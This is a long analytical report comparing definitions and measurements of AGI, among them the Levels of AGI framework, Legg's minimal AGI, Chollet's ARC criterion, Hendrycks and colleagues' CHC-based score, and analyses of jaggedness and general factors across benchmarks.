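The harshest rule treats the other work as a strict bottleneck. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and half on everything else, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even instantaneous coding could then at most double output. Thomas Kwa of METR discussed this limit in a July 2026 note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, after Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. An eightfold rise is incompatible with a strict bottleneck, so people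 must have changed how much other work they do for each piece of code. Kwa argued that AI coding tools had probably more than doubled individual researchers' productivity, though some colleagues at METR disagreed. Some of the extra code could be low-effort trials of ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before.

Genewein and colleagues expect that any tasks still requiring people would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration in AI research. That finding covers only one company, and METR's evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers, where weaknesses in judgment or communication are least likely to appear.

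### Measuring and reporting jaggedness

If both peaks and weak steps matter, a single score will leave out something important. Morris and colleagues therefore want developers to publish *jaggedness profiles*, which compare a model with people on each task. They measure jaggedness against the average of a human group, either typical adults or experts, and count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the group's pattern.

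A model's z-score on a task is its score minus the human average, divided by the human standard deviation. This is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person in the group. Morris and colleagues cap it at a chosen limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score does not dominate. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks.

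Their worked example uses two of Google's models and only two tests, AIME 2025 for mathematics and ARC-AGI-1 for visual reasoning.

| Model | Mathematics z-score | Visual reasoning z-score | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model was better at both tests and less jagged, because its weaker skill improved more. Two tests can illustrate the method but are too few to show much about the models' overall abilities. An index of 0, the smoothest possible score, would mean that a model was equally far above or below people on every task, so a model could get it by being equally bad at everything.

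The cap is a more serious problem for anyone worried about decisive domains. With a cap of 3, a model 3 standard deviations above the human average gets the same z-score as one 30 above. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99th percentile. That would make the cap easier to interpret, but it would still hide how far the highest scores exceed it, so a safety evaluator would also need the uncapped scores.

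Morris and colleagues give several reasons for reporting the whole profile. Two models with the same average can pose different risks. One might be very persuasive but careless with facts, while another is good at cyberattack and easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards. Profiles could also help users avoid trusting a model with an easy task just because it performed brilliantly on another. The researchers also hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that jagged systems may tend to complement workers, who can fill the gaps, while smoother ones may be more likely to replace them.

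Their view of AGI combines breadth and peak performance. A system's level of AGI depends on its *floor*, the general level of ability it reaches across its skills, and its peaks are the abilities that rise above that floor. They doubt that a model with a very low floor would have much effect even if it were excellent at mathematics, since most uses also need some memory and planning. But a model with a moderately high floor and the right peaks might have effects that people expect only from a more advanced AGI.

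### Choosing a summary for the question

For a specific danger, the relevant score is the one in the dangerous domain, and adding unrelated tasks obscures it. A model that can break into hospital networks is no safer for being bad at planning deliveries. *On Jaggedness* observes that scoring a system by its worst task is incautious here, even though it sounds cautious. By the time a very jagged system matches people at its worst task, it will be far beyond them at its best. Within the dangerous domain, however, weakness at individual steps does matter. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could attack a defended network should test evasion as well as break-ins, and consider whether a human accomplice could carry out a step the model can't.

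The minimum is more useful for deciding whether an AI can replace a whole worker, with nobody else doing the tasks it does badly. It should cover only the tasks in that job, and even then it is slightly too strict, because an AI can make up for a weak step by doing better at the others. In the five-step example, the AI would match the person overall once its success at the weak step reached about 61%, well below the person's 90%. The minimum is therefore useful for finding the weak step, but the decision to replace the worker should depend on the success rate for the whole job.

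An average suits general comparisons, such as whether this year's models are better than last year's across many kinds of work. METR needed a broad index to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, since a single benchmark could have jumped for reasons specific to that benchmark. The same index could not have shown whether any of those models could do an accountant's job without help or break into a company network.

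## AGI as human-level performance on most cognitive tasks

The best-known definitions of AGI set a human level for each task and depend on how many tasks a system can do at that level, not on its highest or average score. They differ over whether the system must reach that level on most tasks or all of them, whose performance sets the level, and which tasks count.

### The Levels of AGI framework

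In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for rating AI systems on the way to AGI. One of them was Shane Legg, who had suggested the term two decades earlier. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), begins by reviewing nine earlier ideas about AGI. They thought the Turing test often shows how easy people are to fool. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman had proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million, a test that rewards only profit. Marcus had suggested five tasks, including understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Failing some of these might show that a system was not an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it was.

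From this review they drew six principles for a better definition:

1. Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. An AGI need not think like a person or be conscious.
2. Require both generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already called language models AGIs in 2023, but Morris and colleagues replied that a model also has to get its tasks right reliably.
3. Count cognitive tasks, but do not require physical ones. The cognitive tasks should include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
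4. Ask what a system could do, not whether anyone has put it to work. Laws or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of use.
5. Test realistic tasks that people value, even when they are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe stages on the path to AGI instead of a single finishing line, as engineers do with levels of driving automation.

The framework is a grid. The rows are levels of *performance*, how well a system does a task compared with people. The two columns, narrow and general, stand for *generality*, the range of tasks on which the system reaches that level. The examples below date from 2023.

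| Level | Performance required | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a service in which people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
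| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill being tested. If the comparison group were all adults, even a poor Portuguese translation program would count as Expert, because far more than 90% of adults don't speak Portuguese. In a 2025 revision, Morris and colleagues renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional". A general system at Level 5 would be an ASI.

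AlphaGo belongs in the narrow column because it only plays Go. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models, such as ChatGPT, were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. They therefore rated these models "Emerging AGI" overall. That rating is now out of date, and mathematics has since become one of AI's greatest strengths. But a general system's level still depends on its performance across most tasks, so excellence in one subject does not raise it.

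The grid also shows that people who disagree about AGI may be using the term for different rows. Morris and colleagues placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the Emerging level and OpenAI's at Virtuoso, and thought Competent AGI best matched many of the other definitions.

### What "most tasks" means

Morris and colleagues describe each rating as the "minimum performance over most tasks". This is a coverage rule, because a system must reach the level on most tasks but may fall below it on the rest. Suppose there are 100 tasks and a system must reach a level on 90 of them. Its rating depends only on its 90th-highest score. Raising the 89 higher scores or lowering the other ten to zero would not change the rating. The rule would be a minimum if it required all 100 tasks and a maximum if it required only one.

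Two hypothetical systems show how much this rule can differ from the others. Their scores are percentiles among skilled adults, and any score below the 50th percentile counts as Emerging in this example.

| | Steady system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50 on 91 tasks, 1 on nine tasks | 99 on 89 tasks, 40 on 11 tasks |
| Average | 45.6 | 92.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 40 |
| Rating if 90 tasks must pass | Competent | Emerging |
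| Rating if 85 tasks must pass | Competent | Virtuoso |

The uneven system has the higher maximum, average and minimum, yet it gets the lower rating when a system must pass 90 tasks. Lowering the requirement to 85 tasks raises its rating by three levels. The required share of tasks can therefore greatly affect an uneven system's rating, but Morris and colleagues did not specify it. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are also inconsistent and we still consider them generally intelligent.

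"Levels of AGI" also leaves open which tasks belong on the list and whether some should be compulsory. If the ability to learn new skills were compulsory, for example, a system would have to meet that requirement as well as perform well on most tasks. The paper argues that nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so the test should be a "living benchmark" with an agreed way of adding tasks. Without a task list and a required share of tasks, the framework gives AGI definitions a common form but cannot settle close cases.

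### Degrees of generality

The grid has five levels of performance but only two columns for generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats the grid as a valuable starting point but argues that generality comes in degrees. People need to know how general a system is to forecast its impact reasonably. The paper proposes five degrees, plus a zero for systems that cannot perform any task.

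| Degree | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1: Single speciality | Master one task, without transferring the ability even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Succeed in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
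| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Succeed in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5: Fully general | Do every human cognitive task in every domain | None |

The extra degrees distinguish programs that Morris and colleagues group together in the narrow column. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, plays chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, so it would presumably be G.2 on this scale, one degree above AlphaGo.

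The scale is vaguer about performance, because it has no percentiles and "succeed" could mean anything from passable to brilliant. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both G.3, although Claude could also use tools and handle more complex goals. G.4 is also easier to reach than the "most tasks" standard in the Levels of AGI framework, because a system that succeeded in 55% of domains would qualify.

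The degrees would therefore work better as extra columns in the grid than as a replacement for it. A system would then have a degree of generality at each level of performance. It might be G.4 at the Competent level but only G.2 at the Superhuman level. This description would be longer than a single label, but it would show both the system's breadth and its peaks.

### Minimal AGI and full AGI

Legg's own definition requires broader coverage than the framework he helped write. In a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview with Hannah Fry, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he defined *minimal AGI* as an AI that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A lower bar would let a system count as AGI while failing at things we expect of ordinary people, and many people would not meet a much higher one.

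*Full AGI* would cover everything human minds can achieve, including the rare feats of people like Einstein and Mozart. Legg separates the two because a machine could match ordinary thinking without its builders knowing how to make it produce a new theory of physics or a great symphony.

In December 2025, Legg thought that no system had yet reached even minimal AGI, though he gave a 50% chance that one would by 2028. Models could already use far more languages than any person. But they were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as someone does in a new job, and at some simple visual tasks, such as counting the lines that meet at a point in a network diagram.

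Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages:

1. Give the system a large collection of tasks for which the testers know typical human performance. If it falls short on any of them, it is not an AGI.
2. If it passes, give a team of people a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. They may examine the inside of the system and use any method they like. If they find such a task, the system is not an AGI.

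If the team still finds nothing after a few months, Legg would accept the system as an AGI for most practical purposes.

The search is worth doing even after thousands of successes. If a system passes 3,000 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, testers can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks from that pool. But they would not know how it performs on kinds of task missing from the pool. A team can look for those, concentrating on areas where the system seems weak.

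A system could meet the definition of minimal AGI or Competent AGI without meeting the other, so neither is strictly easier to reach. Imagine a system that matches the median lawyer, accountant and programmer, and does equally well on 95% of all cognitive tasks, but cannot learn a newly invented card game. It could be a Competent AGI, but Legg's rule would exclude it. Another system could be a minimal AGI but not a Competent AGI if it can do everything that ordinary people can do, but is worse than most professionals at their own work.

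Legg wanted to avoid a standard that many people would fail. Requiring median performance on every task is such a standard, and a rule against any failure may be one too. If 95% of people could do each of 100 tasks, and the abilities were unrelated, only about 0.6% of people could do all 100. Real abilities are related, so the true figure would be higher, but a team with two months to study one person would almost certainly find something that most people can do and that person can't. Legg could reply that the comparison is with people in general, not with any one individual. The team could also test a few human volunteers in the same way to learn how many failures are normal for a person.

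### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a similar criterion, that AGI will have arrived when "creating tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes impossible. In 2019 Chollet had created ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 model did very well on them in December 2024, but Chollet wrote in the same article that o3 was not an AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

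Chollet's criterion, like Legg's test, is a search for tasks the system fails, and one clear failure is enough to show that it is not AGI. They differ mainly in when the search ends. Legg gives the testers a few months, whereas Chollet's criterion requires that nobody can invent such a task any more. No finite search can prove that, so in practice people would have to decide when enough ingenious testers had given up.

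Solving a particular set of puzzles does not satisfy the criterion, because somebody may be able to make a new set, as has happened twice with ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard test software. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports 99.9% with an alternative called a provider adapter.

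The first version remained difficult for AI for about five years, while the third was nearly solved in about six months, at least under the more favourable setup. Testers can evidently still invent puzzles that are hard for a new model for a while, but each set is useful for less time. If that continues, AI systems will approach Chollet's criterion gradually, and it will not be obvious when one first meets it.

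"Easy for regular humans" also needs a baseline. Chollet predicted in 2024 that a smart person would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* reports that the average person scored 66%, while five to ten people together could answer every question. If the competition puzzles were equally hard, the entry that scored 91.25% did much better than the average person but still missed puzzles that a small group would have solved.

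### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by coverage, but of economically valuable work instead of cognitive tasks in general. Systems must outperform people at most of this work, not just match them, so the bar for each task is higher. The charter also requires autonomy, which Morris and colleagues treat separately because people can choose how much independence to give a capable system.

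"Most" could refer to most hours of work or most of its value. An economy might consist of 60 hours of nursing and delivery work at $20 an hour, and 40 hours of law and programming at $60 an hour. An AI that outperforms people only at law and programming would cover 40% of the hours but two-thirds of the value, as measured by pay. It would be an AGI if "most" refers to value but not if it refers to hours.

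*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives the best case for an economic definition, that it measures something society cares about. AGI's effect on work will matter however AGI is defined. But economic value is not a cognitive ability. An employer may replace a worker with a machine that is worse but much cheaper, and plenty of human thinking has no price. Morris and colleagues similarly point out that earnings only partly reflect artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. Legg adds that a trading program might make a fortune and be able to do nothing else, so a test based on profit would not show whether a system is general.

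OpenAI has not used the charter's definition consistently. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed an agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes points out that the company gave no result for GDPval, its own test of professional work, which would have been much more relevant to the charter.

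### Who chooses the tasks

All these definitions depend on a list of tasks, and whoever draws up the list can influence the result. For example, a company selling the hypothetical general assistant from the start of this report could leave out Go and delivery planning, the two tasks the assistant does poorly, and truthfully announce that its product beat the human baseline on every task tested.

Aguilera Briones considers this the decisive weakness of claims that AI has reached AGI by outperforming people at many tasks. The paper examines an imagined example, that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass with a favourable list of tasks, but it failed when the standard was a full set of human abilities or skill at learning new kinds of puzzle. These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they do not apply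 to the latest models. Aguilera Briones also did all the scoring alone, but the argument that the same evidence can support opposite verdicts does not depend on the exact scores.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases where incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal without enough scientific, engineering or social merit, and they give OpenAI's economic definition as an example. They also argue that a vague goal permits "conceptual arbitrage", in which developers pursue their own interpretation while outsiders assume they mean something else. They add that many of the communities AI will affect, and experts from many other disciplines, have little say in choosing the goal.

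Sceptics can choose tasks selectively too. Someone who claims that AGI has arrived could reply that Chollet looks for puzzles precisely because AI is bad at them, and that such puzzles matter little if a system can already do most of what an educated adult does for a living. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force. But it is an argument for preferring one definition to another, and people who make it should say so and declare any interest in the outcome.

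The best reply to the criticism is that developers could agree on the human baseline and the required share of tasks before testing starts, then let outsiders supply the tasks. In Legg's search, even a system's harshest critics could choose them. Another way to limit selective choice is to start from research on human thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal, does this by listing the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

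Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that careful work such as the Levels of AGI framework may avoid some of the problems they describe. They still want researchers to pursue many specific goals, because the term AGI attracts so much hype that even a good definition may not help. This is a strong reason not to organise a field around AGI, but a weaker objection to using the term as a description, provided that the speaker states the tasks, the human baseline and the share of tasks required.

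Even with an independent list of tasks, people can disagree about the test conditions. ARC Prize, not OpenAI, chose the games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long record of its work. OpenAI's case for these settings is reasonable, since a person playing a game also remembers recent moves, but the company made it only after seeing a low score. Testers who want the result to settle disagreements should agree on such settings in advance, along with the tasks.

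## Scoring breadth with batteries of cognitive tests

Psychologists have spent more than a century choosing mental tasks and working out how to score people on them. Two groups of AI researchers have drawn on this work to make task lists for AGI, so that neither developers nor their critics have to invent the tasks. One group adds the results up into a single percentage, while the other reports ten results separately.

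### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Marcus, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. The standard is a single educated person rather than the combined knowledge of all educated people. It leaves out physical skills and economic value.

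The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a maze for the way out, at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it, openly or implicitly.

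Hendrycks and colleagues turn the broad abilities into ten components worth 10 points each. Scoring a system takes four steps:

1. Divide each component into narrower abilities and give each one a fixed number of points. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.
2. Describe the task for each ability, with examples and often a pass mark on an exam or benchmark.
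3. Decide whether the system can do the task, and check that it has not simply memorised the answers.
4. Add up the points. A total of 100% means AGI.

In science, a system gets one point if it would earn the top mark in physics, chemistry or biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for university credit. It gets two points if it would do so in at least two of these subjects. In common sense, a system gets two points if it exceeds 85% on a test of everyday physical knowledge and 80% on a test of ordinary moral judgments, and otherwise gets none. Some other tasks have no exact pass mark, so different graders may give the same system different scores.

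Ability beyond the pass marks adds nothing to the total, so the total is closer to a measure of coverage than to an average of raw results. The hardest mathematics tasks are school competition problems and undergraduate calculations, so GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, and a model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
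|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning: solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory: holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage: learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval: recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
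| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not process. GPT-5's worst result was the zero for long-term memory storage. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that developers freeze models after training, so the models start every session with no memory of earlier ones. Adam Khoja is also one of the definition's 33 authors.

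Users can work around the amnesia by feeding old conversations or documents back into the model, but this becomes slow and expensive on projects that last for weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength, here the ability to process very long texts, to hide a weakness.

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, though newer models are more capable. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5 scored 150.0, and Claude Fable 5 reached about 162.5 in June 2026. But the index does not show how many of GPT-5's 43 missing points a newer model would gain, or whether any of them would be for memory storage.

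### Equal weights and a missing ability

A system that got full marks for nine components and nothing for long-term memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues use nearly the same example to warn that their total can mislead, and they recommend publishing each component's score with it. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. This conflicts with their formula, which adds the component scores, so a low score on one doesn't limit how much the others contribute.

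GPT-5's scores are so uneven that its total depends heavily on the weights. It averages 63% on the nine components other than memory storage, so it would score 63% if memory storage carried no weight, and 32% if memory storage carried half of the total weight instead of a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

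A very high threshold removes part of the problem. A system that scores 95% has lost only five points, so it must have at least half marks for every component. It could still lack an entire narrow ability. Linking new pieces of information, such as a face and a name, is worth four points, so a system that could never do this might score 96%. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A later note with Khoja and Hiscott's article reports that newer models have made Khoja more confident in this forecast.

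### How far the scores fall under stricter averages

Fourati thinks an arithmetic mean rewards specialisation, and has recalculated the two models' scores with power means, which give low scores more influence as the exponent falls. GPT-5's average in this calculation is 58%, one point higher than the current figure from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
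| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure (average over all exponents from −1 to 1) | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 loses more than half of its score, and GPT-4 loses about three-quarters. Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for memory storage, which Fourati replaces with 0.0001%. GPT-5's coherence measure of 24% is much less precise than it looks because it depends on that replacement value. Using 1% instead would raise the measure to about 36% and GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%.

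The measure makes clear which abilities to improve. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its coherence measure would more than double, to about 55%. Such a large increase is sensible if the system has to work on the same project for a month, since forgetting everything each day would spoil the rest of its work. The improvement would make hardly any difference to a user who asks one question and leaves.

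Fourati defends the lower figures by noting that they are close to the models' results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, near the lower figure of 24%, and GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on another difficult test, near the lower figure of 7%. This is weak evidence, because a score on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and the coherence measure depends on what replaces the zeros, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to agree.

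Each component score also combines narrower results, so the same choice of average arises within each component. GPT-5's reasoning score is 70% with the arithmetic mean and the weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. With a geometric mean, it is 19% using the same weights and 5% using equal weights. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe, and half marks for finding patterns. The geometric means are much lower because it scored zero on one small test, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

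GPT-4's general knowledge score drops from 80% to 6% in the same way. The model got full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, but none for culture, which includes recognising famous faces and songs. A system that knows this much plainly has more than 6% of an educated adult's knowledge, because areas of knowledge are separate enough that a gap in one does little damage to the rest.

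A calculation with real benchmark results shows that the choice can also reverse a ranking. Fourati collected the published scores of four models on 17 benchmarks from late 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro came first by every kind of average, with a coherence measure of 67%. The order of two of the others depends on the formula:

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, 17 benchmarks | 58.2 | 56.5 |
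| Geometric mean, 17 benchmarks | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Geometric mean without the screen-understanding benchmark | 46.2 | 42.7 |

GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% for understanding computer screens, against 36.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude has the higher geometric mean only because of this result, and GPT-5.1 would lead if it were left out. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and that any overall score depends on the benchmarks included.

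### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* avoids an overall total. Its 13 authors, who include Legg and Morris, draw on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as research on intelligence tests. They list ten cognitive faculties that an AGI should have. Eight are basic:

- *Perception* is taking in information from images, sound or text.
- *Generation* is producing text, speech or actions.
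- *Attention* is focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- *Learning* is acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- *Memory* is storing and retrieving information over time.
- *Reasoning* is drawing valid conclusions.
- *Metacognition* is knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it.
- *Executive functions* include planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

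The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though the researchers want evaluators to measure it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues do include speed, and without it GPT-5's total in their scheme would be 60% instead of 57%.

The evaluation has three stages. In the first, evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent group should check them. They should also vary in format, because a system may do unusually well or badly with one kind of question. In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. In the third, evaluators calculate the system's percentile rank among these people on each faculty.

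The sample should represent adults who have at least finished secondary school, which is a lower and clearer standard than the "well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises earlier proposals, including the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Many of the pass marks in *A Definition of AGI* come from exams and benchmarks. The top Advanced Placement mark often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better among only those pupils who chose to take the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that someone who scored 100% would have mastered every area they test, not just earned a degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably miss points for competition geometry or for keeping time with a musical beat.

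The Google DeepMind researchers prefer a profile to an average, which could hide a serious weakness in one faculty. They expect any such weakness to prevent a system from doing some real tasks that most people can do. They describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but this understates the achievement, because few people reach the median at everything. Even if people's scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten.

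Evaluators who report a profile still have to combine scores from dozens of tasks into one result for memory and another for reasoning. The paper leaves the method open, mentioning both simple aggregation and item response theory, a statistical approach that estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. But a profile leaves the last and most disputed step, weighing memory against reasoning, to the reader.

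The proposal's one large practical gap is that its example profiles show imaginary systems. The researchers say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academics to build more. The scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues is cruder, but it has produced results for two real models.

### The general factor in people and in AI models

An argument for using one number comes from the same research on people. Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold* and infer the general factor, *g*, from it.

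Researchers usually measure the strength of such a factor with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among the people who took the tests. If everyone's scores rose and fell together on all the tests, this sum would capture 100% of the variation. If five tests were unrelated and very many people took them, it would capture about 20%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it typically captures 40–60% in people.

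Different collections of tests produce nearly the same general factor, with correlations above 0.95, and *g* predicts people's school results, job performance and health. Psychologists disagree about its cause. Some think it reflects one underlying capacity, such as the efficiency of the brain. Others think that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of these abilities or because the abilities help each other develop. In that case, *g* is a useful summary of a person's abilities but does not cause them.

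Krakauer looked for a similar factor in AI, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but developers had not reported every result, so only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores. Eight benchmarks had enough overlapping results to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. Krakauer then measured the general factor in several subsets of the data with complete results.

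| Models | Number of models | Number of benchmarks | Variation captured by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete results | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The five benchmarks tested general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Part of the 90% arises because newer models do better on all five. Krakauer removed this effect by subtracting the score predicted by each model's release date, which lowered the figure to 77%.

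Krakauer also cites a much larger 2024 analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. They studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They called it "achievement" rather than intelligence because the benchmarks mostly measured knowledge the models had already acquired and gave little evidence that they could solve new kinds of problems.

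The fall in Krakauer's title is the drop from 92% to 77%, and perhaps to 64%. Krakauer explains the drop by saying that until early 2024 developers all built larger models and trained them on more data, and then began to specialise in areas such as long reasoning and tool use. This is plausible, but the samples are tiny. With seven models and five benchmarks, randomly shuffled scores can produce a "general factor" of up to about 58%. The 64% figure comes from only four models, too few for a statistical test, and Krakauer treats it as provisional. None of the tests that were possible confirmed a second factor.

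The benchmarks may explain some of the drop. By 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of them, and when scores are nearly the same, chance has more influence on the differences between them. That would weaken the correlations even if no developer had specialised.

Krakauer also sees evidence of specialisation in the correlations between benchmarks that remain after removing the general factor. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to nearly zero, and if some are above zero, others must be below it. Five sets of scores with this property have an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not the models face any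 trade-off.

The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics and graduate science remained positively correlated, at 0.59, as did school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53, but school arithmetic and graduate science were negatively correlated, at −0.80. This suggests that some models are relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine procedures, although 19 models is a small sample.

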